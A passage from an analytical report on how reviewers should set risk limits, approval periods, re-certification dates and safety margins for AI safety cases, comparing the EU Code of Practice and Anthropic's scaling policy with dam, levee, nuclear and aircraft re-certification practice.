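AI developers mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, and European policy encourages this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks companies to define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be defined in terms of capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Adding estimates of the risk itself to the tiers is optional. Another measure requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

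A capability tier has the same weakness that a Dutch flood limit would have if officials forgot about evacuation. It keeps harm within bounds only while the other factors in the calculation stay the same. A model can gain ten times as many users, or lose its best safeguard, without moving up a tier. A developer that can't estimate risk may still have nothing better than a tier. It can attach a list of conditions to the tier, like the one in the second section, and say how long it expects them to hold by giving a date.

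The Code requires companies to look ahead. Under Measure 4.2, a company that can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must act before proceeding, so that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". It must also include a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. But the Code doesn't define "soon", so two companies could follow Measure 4.2 with very different periods in mind.

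Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For the weapons thresholds, they should argue that people who use or steal the model will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

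The policy doesn't quantify "significantly" or set a period over which the argument must hold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument. These are fair reasons to avoid numbers, but an argument without numbers can still have an end date. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it could state that each argument is meant to hold until the next report.

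A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed progress up further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, so a year at double speed would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

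Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This makes the threshold hard to apply quickly, because it takes several releases to measure a pace. The uncertainty range of METR's estimate for Anthropic includes the threshold, and METR used its own baseline. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

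### Judging a model against a worsening world

Anthropic's policy also allows marginal risk analysis, in which the company argues that its models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and uses this argument to help justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

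Anthropic justifies this by pointing to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is hard to dispute where attackers can already download an equally helpful model. The EU Code has a similar provision for theft, which exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

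The February 2026 version of the policy introduced most of these changes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and think it is better to admit the constraint than to keep a promise to pause that the company would not honour. The escape clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that relying on such a clause would give the company a reason to call its added risk small even when it wasn't.

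The new policy does not remove that incentive, since Anthropic can still go ahead more easily if it finds that its models add little risk. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still became more positive about the policy as they studied it, mainly because it requires Anthropic to publish more.

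A more basic problem is that the risk level used for comparison rises over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from all AI systems is 2%, and that each new model raises that chance by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. After ten releases the chance is 5.2%, and the eleventh developer compares its model's added risk with 5.2% rather than the original 2%.

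The comparison also makes sense only where one model can replace another, as it can for an attacker. A rival's equally error-prone agent doesn't make the invented agent any less likely to cause a severe incident through its own mistake, and it adds its own risk to the total.

The Bureau of Reclamation's rule for changes to its dams deals with part of this problem. A change should not appreciably increase the risk from the dam or from all the bureau's dams together, and the risk before the change should typically already be below the acceptance threshold. The bureau makes an exception that resembles Anthropic's argument. It may take over a dangerous dam if leaving it with an owner who can't maintain it would put the public at greater risk, but its staff must analyse the risk first. The bureau can apply such a rule because it is responsible for all its dams and can add up their risks, but nobody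 has that position among AI developers.

A reviewer should therefore keep the acceptance threshold absolute. An argument about marginal risk may sometimes be a good reason to deploy a system that fails the threshold, but the safety case should then record that the system failed. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

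### Four approvals, each within the limit

An absolute limit can still let risk build up if it applies to each approval separately. Suppose the invented agent's developer wants four six-month approvals in a row. Without changes, the agent would fail at the first renewal, because its chance of causing a severe incident in months seven to twelve would be 2.7%. So at each renewal the developer adds safeguards that bring the monthly chance back to about 0.1%, and it then starts doubling again. ENW describes the same sawtooth pattern for levees, whose flood chance drops when engineers strengthen them and then climbs until the next round of works.

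Each approval stays within 1%. If each one uses the whole allowance, the chance of at least one severe incident over the two years is

1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9%.

Every reviewer applied the limit correctly, but none of them had to calculate or accept this figure. The developer's task also gets harder with each approval. Without the added safeguards, the risk would have grown 23-fold by the start of the fourth approval.

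Shorter approvals make the problem worse. Twelve one-month approvals at 1% each would allow an 11% chance over a year. A developer could loosen the limit by asking for more frequent reviews, which are otherwise a good thing.

Risk adds up across copies and products too. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car fault that kills about one person a year for every 100,000 cars. The fault causes 0.01 deaths a year if the maker sells 1,000 cars and 100 if it sells 10 million, although the risk to each driver is the same. Likewise, a developer with ten different agents, each at the 1% limit for the same six months, would have a 9.6% chance of at least one severe incident if the agents fail independently.

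### A lifetime budget, a cap or a rolling limit

One remedy is to set a limit for the system's whole life. The reviewer could allow 1% over two years and divide it among the four approvals, giving each about 0.25%. The agent would have to start each approval period with a monthly chance of 0.026%, about a quarter of its present rate. At its present rate, it would reach the first period's limit soon after the second month.

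A lifetime budget requires someone to choose the lifetime in advance and keep a running total of estimates that may each be badly wrong. The developer could also get a new budget by releasing the same agent under a different name, so the budget has to apply to the service, whichever model runs it.

A threshold over a period also faces an objection in principle, because the risk from a year is over once that year has passed without an incident. An agent that has used up its budget may therefore be no more dangerous next month than a new agent the reviewer would approve. But the public is exposed to the whole series of approvals, and a reviewer who always ignores the past could keep granting another 1% forever. This is a good reason to plan the series in advance, but not to replace an old agent with an equally risky new one.

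The reviewer could instead cap the rate, for example at 0.1% in any month. The reviewer then doesn't have to set a lifetime or keep a running total. But because the agent's risk grows, it must still be under the cap in the last month of each approval, so the agent must start at 0.042%. The developer therefore has to pay for stronger safeguards in the early months than the cap requires. A brief rise above the cap also counts as a breach, even if it adds almost nothing to the total risk. And a cap does not limit that total. An agent that stays at exactly 0.1% a month has an 11% chance of causing at least one severe incident over ten years.

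Some engineering rules limit the chance of failure in each year, and others limit it over a longer period. ENW explains that Dutch flood law sets a limit for each year, so a levee manager can't make up for a dangerous year with several safe ones. The Eurocode, a European standard for buildings and other structures, limits the chance of failure over 50 or 100 years and lets the yearly chance vary sharply within that time. Locks that form part of a flood defence have to meet both the yearly limit in flood law and the longer-term limit in building rules.

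The Dutch yearly limit applies to any twelve consecutive months of a structure's working life. A reviewer of an AI safety case could set a similar rolling limit, such as at most a 1% chance of a severe incident in any twelve consecutive months, however many approvals fall within them. The developer would then gain nothing from splitting the year into shorter approval periods.

The table compares these limits for the agent, assuming that each approval lasts six months and that the risk doubles every four months but returns to its starting level at each renewal.

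| Limit | Monthly chance at the start of each approval | Highest monthly chance | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per six-month approval | 0.104% | 0.25% | 3.9% |
| 1% in any twelve months | 0.052% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% in any month | 0.042% | 0.10% | 1.6% |
| 1% over two years | 0.026% | 0.06% | 1.0% |

The rolling limit is the best default. It prevents the build-up within a year and doesn't require anyone to guess how long the agent will be in use. In this example, the developer would have to make the agent twice as safe at the start of each approval as the six-month limit requires. Risk would still build up to 9.6% over ten years. People accept a similar build-up behind levees because they benefit every year from living there. A lifetime budget is worth its extra difficulty where a single event would be an irreversible catastrophe.

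A reviewer can add a signalling value to any of these limits. With a cap of 0.1% a month and the Dutch factor of three, the signalling value would be 0.033%. The agent would start every approval at 0.042%, already above that value, so its developer would always have to be working on the next safeguard.

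## Set the review date and what must be shown again

A reviewer who has a risk limit for a period and an estimate of how fast the risk grows can calculate how long the approval should last. It is harder to decide what the developer must prove again when the approval ends, because a review held on time can still repeat an old mistake.

### From the limit to a date

The reviewer adds up the monthly chances from the day of approval and stops at the last month in which the total is within the limit. For the invented agent, the approval lasts ten months if the chance stays at 0.1% a month. If the chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every four months, the total is 0.96% after six months and 1.24% after seven, so the approval can last only six. By then the monthly chance has risen to 0.28%.

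A formula gives roughly the same answer without the adding up. If the monthly chance starts at r and doubles every d months, and the limit is L, the approval can last about

d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × L / (r × d))

months, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For the agent this gives 5.8 months. It is slightly less than six because the formula treats growth as continuous.

The table shows how many whole months an approval can last under the 1% limit, for the starting rates and growth rates used earlier.

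| Monthly chance at the start | No growth | Doubles every four months | Doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 33 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The growth rate matters most for systems that start out fairly safe. At a starting risk of 0.3% a month, an approval can last only two or three months whatever the growth rate, but at 0.03%, a wrong guess about growth could make the approval two years too long.

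Growth also limits how far better safeguards can extend an approval. If the risk rate stayed constant, halving the agent's starting risk would extend the approval from ten months to twenty. If the risk doubles every four months, the same improvement extends it only from six months to nine. However safe the agent already is, halving its risk again adds at most one doubling time, here four months.

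A reviewer who can't tell whether the risk doubles every four months or every two should choose the shorter approval, four months rather than six. A delay between testing and approval also shortens how long the approval can last. If the risk doubles every four months and the developer finishes its tests two months before the approval begins, the agent's monthly risk has already risen to 0.14% by the first day, and the approval can last only four months instead of six. Under a rolling limit of 1% in any twelve months, a six-month approval that uses 0.96% leaves almost nothing for the rest of the year, so the reviewer could renew it only if the developer had made the agent far safer.

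### How engineers re-certify

Re-certification is a scheduled review in which the developer must show again that a system is safe enough, or the system loses its approval. Engineers in older industries have held scheduled reviews for decades, but in many cases the approval continues unless someone acts to end it.

American hydropower dams have needed independent inspections at least every five years since 1965, according to the Federal Register's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022). The regulator introduced them to supplement visits by its own staff. Under the current rules, known as Part 12D (eCFR, *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant*, 2022), a dam's owner proposes the reviewers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. At least one must be a licensed engineer with ten years' experience of dams, none may have been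 the owner's employee in the previous two years, and nobody may review their own earlier work. The team files a preliminary report 30 days before the inspection starts. FERC can postpone the inspection if the report doesn't show that the team is prepared, but the postponement doesn't excuse a missed deadline.

Reviews alternate between periodic inspections and comprehensive assessments. In a periodic inspection, the team examines the dam, studies the monitoring data and reports what has changed since the last review, including floods, earthquakes, repairs, operating procedures and the number of people living downstream. Every ten years, the team carries out a comprehensive assessment, in which it also reviews the drawings and the assumptions and calculations behind the original safety analyses. It compares these with current engineering practice and redoes calculations where necessary. If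 the team can't check an analysis, or disagrees with it, it must recommend a new one.

The owner then has 60 days to submit a plan for dealing with the recommendations. The plan can propose doing nothing, as long as the owner justifies that in detail. FERC can approve the plan or change it. The owner reports on progress every year until the work is finished. A reviewer who finds an urgent danger must tell the owner immediately, and the owner must tell FERC.

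In England, an independent engineer from a government-approved panel inspects each high-risk reservoir at least every ten years, and can set an earlier date for the next inspection. The engineer examines the condition of the dam and whether its spillway is adequate. A second engineer monitors the reservoir between inspections and can call for a new inspection at any time. The owner must do any work the inspecting engineer says is needed for safety, and the Environment Agency can enforce this. Reviews of an AI system could also have a maximum interval, which the last reviewer could shorten.

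Most countries with nuclear power require a periodic safety review of each plant about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current safety standards, including those written after it was built, and examines ageing, hazards from earthquakes and floods, and lessons from accidents elsewhere. The regulator then assesses the operator's review. The process usually leads to a list of improvements with deadlines, but a regulator can stop a plant from running if the operator can't justify its safety.

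Large airliners have a stricter arrangement called the limit of validity. Repeated flights can produce many small cracks in an airframe at once, which together weaken it far more than one crack would. Under a US rule adopted in 2010, the manufacturer must state how many flights or flying hours its fatigue evidence covers, and the regulator approves that number. Once an aircraft reaches the limit, the airline must stop flying it, even if nobody has shown that it is unsafe, until someone produces new evidence from tests, analysis and aircraft in service and wins approval for a higher limit.

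The aircraft limit also counts use instead of time, which would suit an AI agent. If the invented agent's one-in-a-billion chance per task stayed the same, the 1% limit would allow about ten million tasks, however quickly customers used them. Counting tasks would therefore account for growth in use without a forecast, but not for growth in the danger of each task, so the approval needs an end date too. If the agent starts at a million tasks a month, and use and danger per task both double every eight months, it completes about 7.5 million tasks in its six-month approval period. The approval could end on 30 June or after 7.5 million tasks, whichever comes first.

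### What the reviews missed at Oroville and Edenville

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, water got under the concrete slab of its main spillway and lifted part of the slab. The flow then eroded the weak rock below. Operators limited the flow down the damaged spillway, the lake rose, and water went over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The hillside below eroded so fast that the authorities ordered more than 180,000 people to leave.

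The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that engineers had carried out substantial reviews of the dam about every five years from 1973 to 2014, and that the owner and two regulators had also inspected it regularly. But the five-year reviews tended to concentrate on changes since the previous review, and the main weaknesses had been there since construction. The team found no record that anyone had ever reviewed the design, construction and performance of the spillway slab in detail.

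Some of the warning signs were visible soon after construction, when the slab cracked along its drains and far more water flowed from the drains than the designers had intended. An observer in 1969 called the flows "mystifying". Later inspectors repeatedly recorded the cracks and the flows but came to regard them as normal. The forensic team concluded that more frequent inspections would probably not have helped.

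The reviewers also relied on summaries that contradicted the evidence behind them. Geologists had recorded deeply weathered rock before construction, but the final geological report left out the detailed borehole logs. In the early to mid-2000s, outside groups asked whether the hillside would erode. The owner, California's Department of Water Resources, reviewed the question very briefly and concluded that the bedrock would not erode. A 2009 study assumed that only three to four feet of material could wash away, although a table in the same study listed soil and weathered rock down to 36.5 feet.

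In 2014 a review team came close to finding the problem when it considered a failure of the spillway slab. The team dismissed the concern because such a failure would not release the whole reservoir and because it believed the rock would resist erosion. It also judged the slab in good condition, possibly because it mistook repairs made in 2013 for 2009 repairs that had lasted.

After the incident, FERC's own panel reviewed the five-year inspections and recommended improvements (FERC, 2018). The revised rules of 2022 introduced the present ten-year comprehensive assessment, but owners of dams that had already been through the older inspections have until the end of 2038 to file their first one.

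Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed on 19 May 2020, after heavy rain had raised its lake to a record level. Regulators had worried for years that its spillways were too small for an extreme flood. In 2018 FERC revoked the owner's licence to generate power, largely because the owner had not enlarged the spillways, and the state took over supervising the dam. An independent forensic team concluded in 2022 that the dam had failed in a different way. Loose, wet sand that had been in the embankment since the 1920s suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a liquid. Water did not flow over the top of the embankment where it gave way.

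The concern about the spillways was reasonable, but it drew attention away from the embankment. The dam also still held back a lake after its licence was revoked. A developer could face a similar problem if an agent fails its review after customers have come to rely on it, or after someone has copied the model. Withdrawing approval reduces the risk only if the developer can reduce or stop the agent's use.

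An AI safety case can involve both a growing risk and an error that was there from the start. More frequent reviews help with the growing risk, but they don't correct the error if each review starts from the previous one. A developer that reruns the same capture-the-flag exercises every six months may find no change and still not learn whether the exercises resemble real attacks.

### Review dates in AI practice

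The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the main rules on timing for AI developers that have signed the EU Code. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model among its most capable on the market. The update must include the results of a full risk assessment and a list of changes since the last report.

Six months happens to be the right review interval for the invented agent. If its risk doubled every two months instead, the chance of at least one severe incident in six months would be 1.7%.

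There are three exemptions from the six-month update. A company can skip it if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as its tools and access) have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process.

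The first exemption is the most worrying for a changing world, because a model can stay the same while its surroundings become more dangerous. Customers could double the number of copies, or attackers could learn a new jailbreak. A company might reasonably read "affordances" as covering some of these changes, but the wording is ambiguous. The second exemption makes sense for the company's staff, who would otherwise assess two models within weeks, but customers may keep using the old model after the new one arrives. If the old model is by then no longer among the company's most capable, the six-month rule stops applying to it.

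To use the third exemption, a company must show, among other things, that the model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks and that the company foresees no materially different route to harm. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or apply the full requirements. The agent's monthly risk would grow 2.8-fold over those six months.

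Measure 7.6 also requires an earlier update, whatever the calendar says, when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The examples cover much of what the exemptions leave out:

- one of the conditions of invalidity that the company listed in its own report has come true;
- further training, new tools or more inference compute have materially changed the model, or will do so;
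- people are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings have cast doubt on the original tests, or testing methods have materially improved.

The last of these is unusual and valuable because it makes a better test a reason to look again even if nothing has gone wrong. The company must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the company must complete the assessment before releasing the change.

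These triggers work only if the company notices the change, so they can't replace the scheduled date. The scheduled review can also miss problems, because companies need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This saves a lot of pointless work, but reviewers can misjudge what is still appropriate, as they did with the rock at Oroville. A company should therefore have to give a reason for each part it carries forward, and should repeat the whole assessment from time to time even if it thinks nothing has changed.

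If a review shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, which can include new safeguards, limits on who may use the model, withdrawal or recall. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, though the AI Office receives the report.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication, so an older model that is still available remains covered after a better one is released. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports had analysed.

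Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. For an internal model that it judges significantly riskier, it has 30 days to publish one. These updates are triggered by new models, and Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", so a change in how customers or attackers use an existing model would normally wait for the next Risk Report.

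In each report, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards departed from what the last report said, and assess whether its decisions since then to use new models internally still look reasonable given what it has learned. This is a useful check on past forecasts. Few of the other review rules described here require decision-makers to revisit their own choices in this way.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move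 towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

Anthropic used to decide when to assess its models partly by how much computing went into them. Its October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation had built up. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do.

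A trigger like this shortens the interval automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold. At double the pace, it takes less than four months. But the trigger misses changes that have nothing to do with training, such as a new group of attackers. Capabilities can also rise faster than expected from training compute.

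The earlier policy had also required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's version history that one round finished three days late because its teams were improving elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A shorter interval can therefore make a system look safer than it is, if testers have too little time to draw out what the model can do.

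### Evidence that goes out of date at its own rate

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose setting the review date by how fast the evidence loses its value, whereas a fixed interval treats all evidence alike. Decision-makers set in advance how confident the available evidence must make them in a decision, such as keeping a system in use. The system needs re-certification when their confidence falls below that level. This can happen even if the system itself has not deteriorated, because users, competitors and regulations change.

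As an illustration, they let confidence fall exponentially:

confidence after t months = C × e^(−λt),

where C is the confidence at approval and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose that confidence starts at 95% and must stay above 90%. If λ is 1% a month, the evidence lasts about five months, and if it is 5% a month, about one. Srivastava and Sah think a simple classifier in a stable setting might keep its approval for years, while an agent in a changing market might need re-certification within weeks.

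The principle is sound, but nobody can yet use the formula to set a date. Srivastava and Sah give no measured value of λ for any AI system and present their confidence score as a concept rather than a measurement method. They acknowledge that real evidence often loses its value suddenly, for example when someone deploys a competing system. A smooth curve fitted to six uneventful months would not predict such a drop.

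The curve's shape is also a problem for a risk like the agent's. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, whereas the agent's risk rises slowly at first and then faster. A developer that fitted the formula to the first few months could set the later reviews too far apart.

It makes more sense to give each kind of evidence its own review date. A developer can find out how quickly a result goes out of date by repeating the test and recording how much the result changes. Jailbreak tests may go out of date in weeks because attackers keep inventing new methods, so a developer might repeat them every month. It might repeat capability tests every three months with the best scaffold then available, and rebuild the whole argument once a year. The Code allows this, since it calls for lighter tests at trigger points that companies choose in advance, such as a date or an increase in users. The whole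 approval should still end no later than the date given by the risk calculation.

### How long outside evaluators get

Frequent reviews can become shallow, and outside evaluators already have little time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. They say evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, though they did not survey how often this happens.

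They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing benchmarks and basic attacks to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. An evaluator with a week can therefore do little more than renew the previous conclusion. By comparison, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had three months, mostly to examine an argument rather than run tests.

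Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release. They also note that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators are testing something different from what the company sells.

These objections apply mainly to the first approval. At a renewal, customers are already using the system, so the evaluators don't delay a launch. The evaluators can start long before the approval expires if the developer keeps the approved version available to them. The developer still has to pay for staff time and security, but it can spread the work over months.

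The reviewers can start early and still have recent measurements if they do the slow work first and measure last. For an approval that ends on 30 June, they could spend April and May tracing the argument back to its evidence and designing new tests, then run the tests in early June. The results would then be only a few weeks old when the new approval begins.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching the depth of evaluators' access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. After a large jump in capability, they might also need to fine-tune the model and see some of its internal workings. For a renewal, the reviewer should measure the change from the last full assessment, because a series of minor updates can add up to a very different system.

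### A checklist for more than a renewal

A review of the invented agent should include the following work, with at least one reviewer who had no part in the last approval:

1. Before reading the old safety case, list the ways the agent could now cause a severe incident. Compare the two lists afterwards and explain every difference.
2. Trace each claim that the case depends on back to the original test records. A summary from an earlier review does not count as evidence.
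3. List every odd result or repeated alarm that earlier reviewers accepted as normal. Find the cause of each, or treat it as unexplained.
4. Check the last forecast. The approval assumed that the monthly risk would grow 2.8-fold in six months. If the best available precursor, such as blocked attempts per month, rose fivefold instead, the risk may be doubling about every two and a half months, and the next approval should be shorter.
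5. Repeat the important tests twice, once exactly as before to measure the change, and once with the best tools and elicitation now available.
6. Go through the conditions of invalidity and record the current value of each, even if no alarm from live data has gone off.
7. Ask whether the agent would win approval today if it were new. If it falls short of current practice, the developer must show that the difference doesn't matter.
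8. Give a reason for every piece of old evidence that the new case reuses, and the date when someone last checked it from scratch.
9. Publish any disagreement among the reviewers with their conclusion, as Part 12D reviewers must record theirs.
10. Decide before the review begins what will happen if the agent fails or the review is late. If risk rises in proportion to use, cutting the agent's tasks to about a third would bring its monthly chance from 0.28% back to 0.1%. If the developer can't make such a cut, the approval should end on its date.

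## Size the safety margin

The safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the risk it measures now and the level at which risk becomes unacceptable. The margin has to be wide enough to cover any error in that measurement, plus the growth in risk while the developer responds. Cutting an agent's use to a third takes some time, and building a better safeguard takes longer.

### What the margin has to cover

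| Part of the margin | What can happen | How a developer can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next review | The capability or the risk rises after the test | The growth rate and the time between reviews |
| Lead time | It goes on rising while the developer builds and installs a new safeguard | How long the last few safeguards took |
| Measurement error | Weak elicitation hides part of what the model can do, or the test differs from real use | How far earlier results moved when someone repeated the test with better tools |
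| Weakening of safeguards | Attackers find a new jailbreak, or someone switches off a monitor | How far the safeguards' success rates fell between earlier tests |

The parts a margin needs depend on the threshold. The invented agent has a limit on its total chance of a severe incident over the approval period, and the estimate the reviewer compares with that limit already includes growth during the period. Adding a margin for the same growth would count it twice. With a capability threshold, the developer compares one test result with a fixed level, so the margin has to allow for growth.

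The agent also needs a margin for lead time, the time it takes to build a new safeguard after a failed review. Its total reaches 0.96% in six months, against a limit of 1%. If it then fails its review and keeps running for two more months while the developer builds the safeguard, the total reaches about 1.6%. To stay within the limit for all eight months, the agent would have to start at 0.063% a month instead of 0.1%. Or the reviewer could hold the review after four months and leave the last two of the six for the repair. The gap between the two Dutch flood limits also provides time for repairs. A developer that can suspend the agent on the day it fails needs no margin for lead time.

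### Freeboard

Levee builders have long added freeboard, which is extra height above the water level they expect in the design flood. In the United States, a riverside levee normally needs at least three feet of freeboard above the 100-year flood before the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) will show the land behind it as protected on its flood maps. It needs another foot near bridges and other places that constrict the flow, and an extra half foot at its upstream end. FEMA can accept less if an engineering analysis supports it, but never less than two feet.

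The three feet cover waves, blocked bridges, errors in the calculation and faster runoff from new buildings upstream. The rule is easy to apply and check because nobody has to work out how much of the height is for each. But the same three feet give very different protection in different places. They may hold back a flood much larger than the design flood on a wide, flat river, but only slightly larger in a narrow valley, where the water rises quickly as the flow increases.

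In the 1990s the US Army Corps of Engineers began replacing fixed freeboard with a calculation of how likely a levee is to contain a given flood, allowing for the errors in the estimate. For flood maps, it looks for at least a 90% chance that the levee would contain the 100-year flood.

Fifty years of records on the imaginary river give a 100-year flood of 2,150 cubic metres per second, with a standard error of about 143. For 90% assurance, the levee must hold 1.28 standard errors more, or about 2,330. A hundred years of records would cut this extra allowance from about 180 to about 130, but would not reduce the other 150 that the engineer in the earlier example needed for the future rise in floods. Better measurement shrinks only one part of the margin, which is a good reason to keep the parts separate.

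### Climate allowances and sea-level scenarios

In England, the Environment Agency publishes climate change allowances that planners add to present-day flood estimates. For rivers, the allowance is a percentage of peak flow that varies by catchment and period (the 2020s, 2050s and 2080s). Each catchment and period has a "central" figure in the middle of the projections, a "higher central" figure above 70% of them, and an "upper end" figure above 95%. Planners use the central figure for most buildings in flood zones and the higher central figure for essential infrastructure. The margin therefore depends on where the structure is, how long it must last and how much harm its failure would do.

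The allowances for sea level work similarly. On the coast of East Anglia, the higher central allowance is 5.8 millimetres a year until 2035 and rises in steps to 13 millimetres a year after 2095, for a total of 1.20 metres between 2000 and 2125. The upper end allowance totals 1.60 metres over the same period. In the north-west, where the land is still rising after the last ice age, the totals are 1.01 and 1.41 metres.

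US federal agencies use scenarios instead. Their 2022 report has five, in which the global sea level in 2100 is between 0.3 and 2.0 metres higher than in 2000. The range for 2050 is only 0.15 to 0.43 metres. An engineer designing something to last until 2050 can therefore cover every scenario fairly cheaply, while one designing for 2100 has to choose which scenarios to cover.

The scenarios for an AI agent diverge much sooner. If its risk doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year. If it doubles every two months, it grows eightfold in six months and 64-fold in a year. A margin that covers both scenarios may be practical for a few months, but hardly for a year.

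### NOAA Atlas 15

An engineer needs a correct figure for present rainfall before adding a margin for the future. Many American engineers size drains, culverts and flood defences with Atlas 14, the rainfall statistics of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Atlas 14 assumes that the climate is not changing, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) notes that in some states NOAA had not updated it for twenty years. Shetty and Ghosh (2026), in *The Art of Resilient Substation Design for 500-Year Storm Events*, estimate that extreme rainfall is underestimated by about 20% to 50% as a result. An error of that size could use up a levee's freeboard even without further climate change.

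NOAA designed the replacement, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first uses trends in past rainfall to estimate present-day risk, and the second uses climate models to project future risk. Volume 1 is an updated constant, like the one that did well in the test on flood records, and Volume 2 would supply the allowance for growth.

It is unclear whether engineers will get the second volume. The Daily Herald reported that a review ordered by the US Commerce Secretary in 2025 had put it on hold. ABC17 News later reported that NOAA had permission to continue both volumes through the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. But Smith's (2025) presentation for NOAA describes the full release as a single volume of present-day estimates. NOAA had planned to publish figures for the lower 48 states in 2026 and for the rest of the country in 2027. The work was still in progress in May, when NOAA's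 *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) covered both Atlas 15 and a new volume of Atlas 14 for the East Coast.

If only the first volume appears, engineers will have a better starting point but must still choose their own allowance for growth. An AI developer is in the same position after a good round of tests.

### Building high now or raising the wall later

An engineer who doesn't know how fast floods will grow can build a levee high enough for the worst scenario, or build a lower one that can be raised later. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, engineers strengthening sea dikes add half a metre for sea-level rise and make the crest wider than it needs to be, so a later generation can add another layer on top without rebuilding the whole dike.

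In an invented example, adding an extra metre to a levee costs $10 million now. The alternative is to spend $3 million on a wider base now and $14 million on the extra metre later, if it is needed. Future spending is discounted at 3% a year. If the need would arise in ten years, building the wider base first is cheaper on average as long as the chance of needing the extra metre is below 67%. If it would arise in twenty years, the break-even chance is 90%. Beyond about 24 years, waiting is cheaper even if the extra metre is certain to be needed.

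Building a levee high now is cheaper when the extra height will almost certainly be needed soon, or when returning to the site is expensive. A levee that can be raised later is better value when the need is distant or doubtful. However, it depends on people noticing the need in time and finding the money, and it must have enough margin to last until they finish the work.

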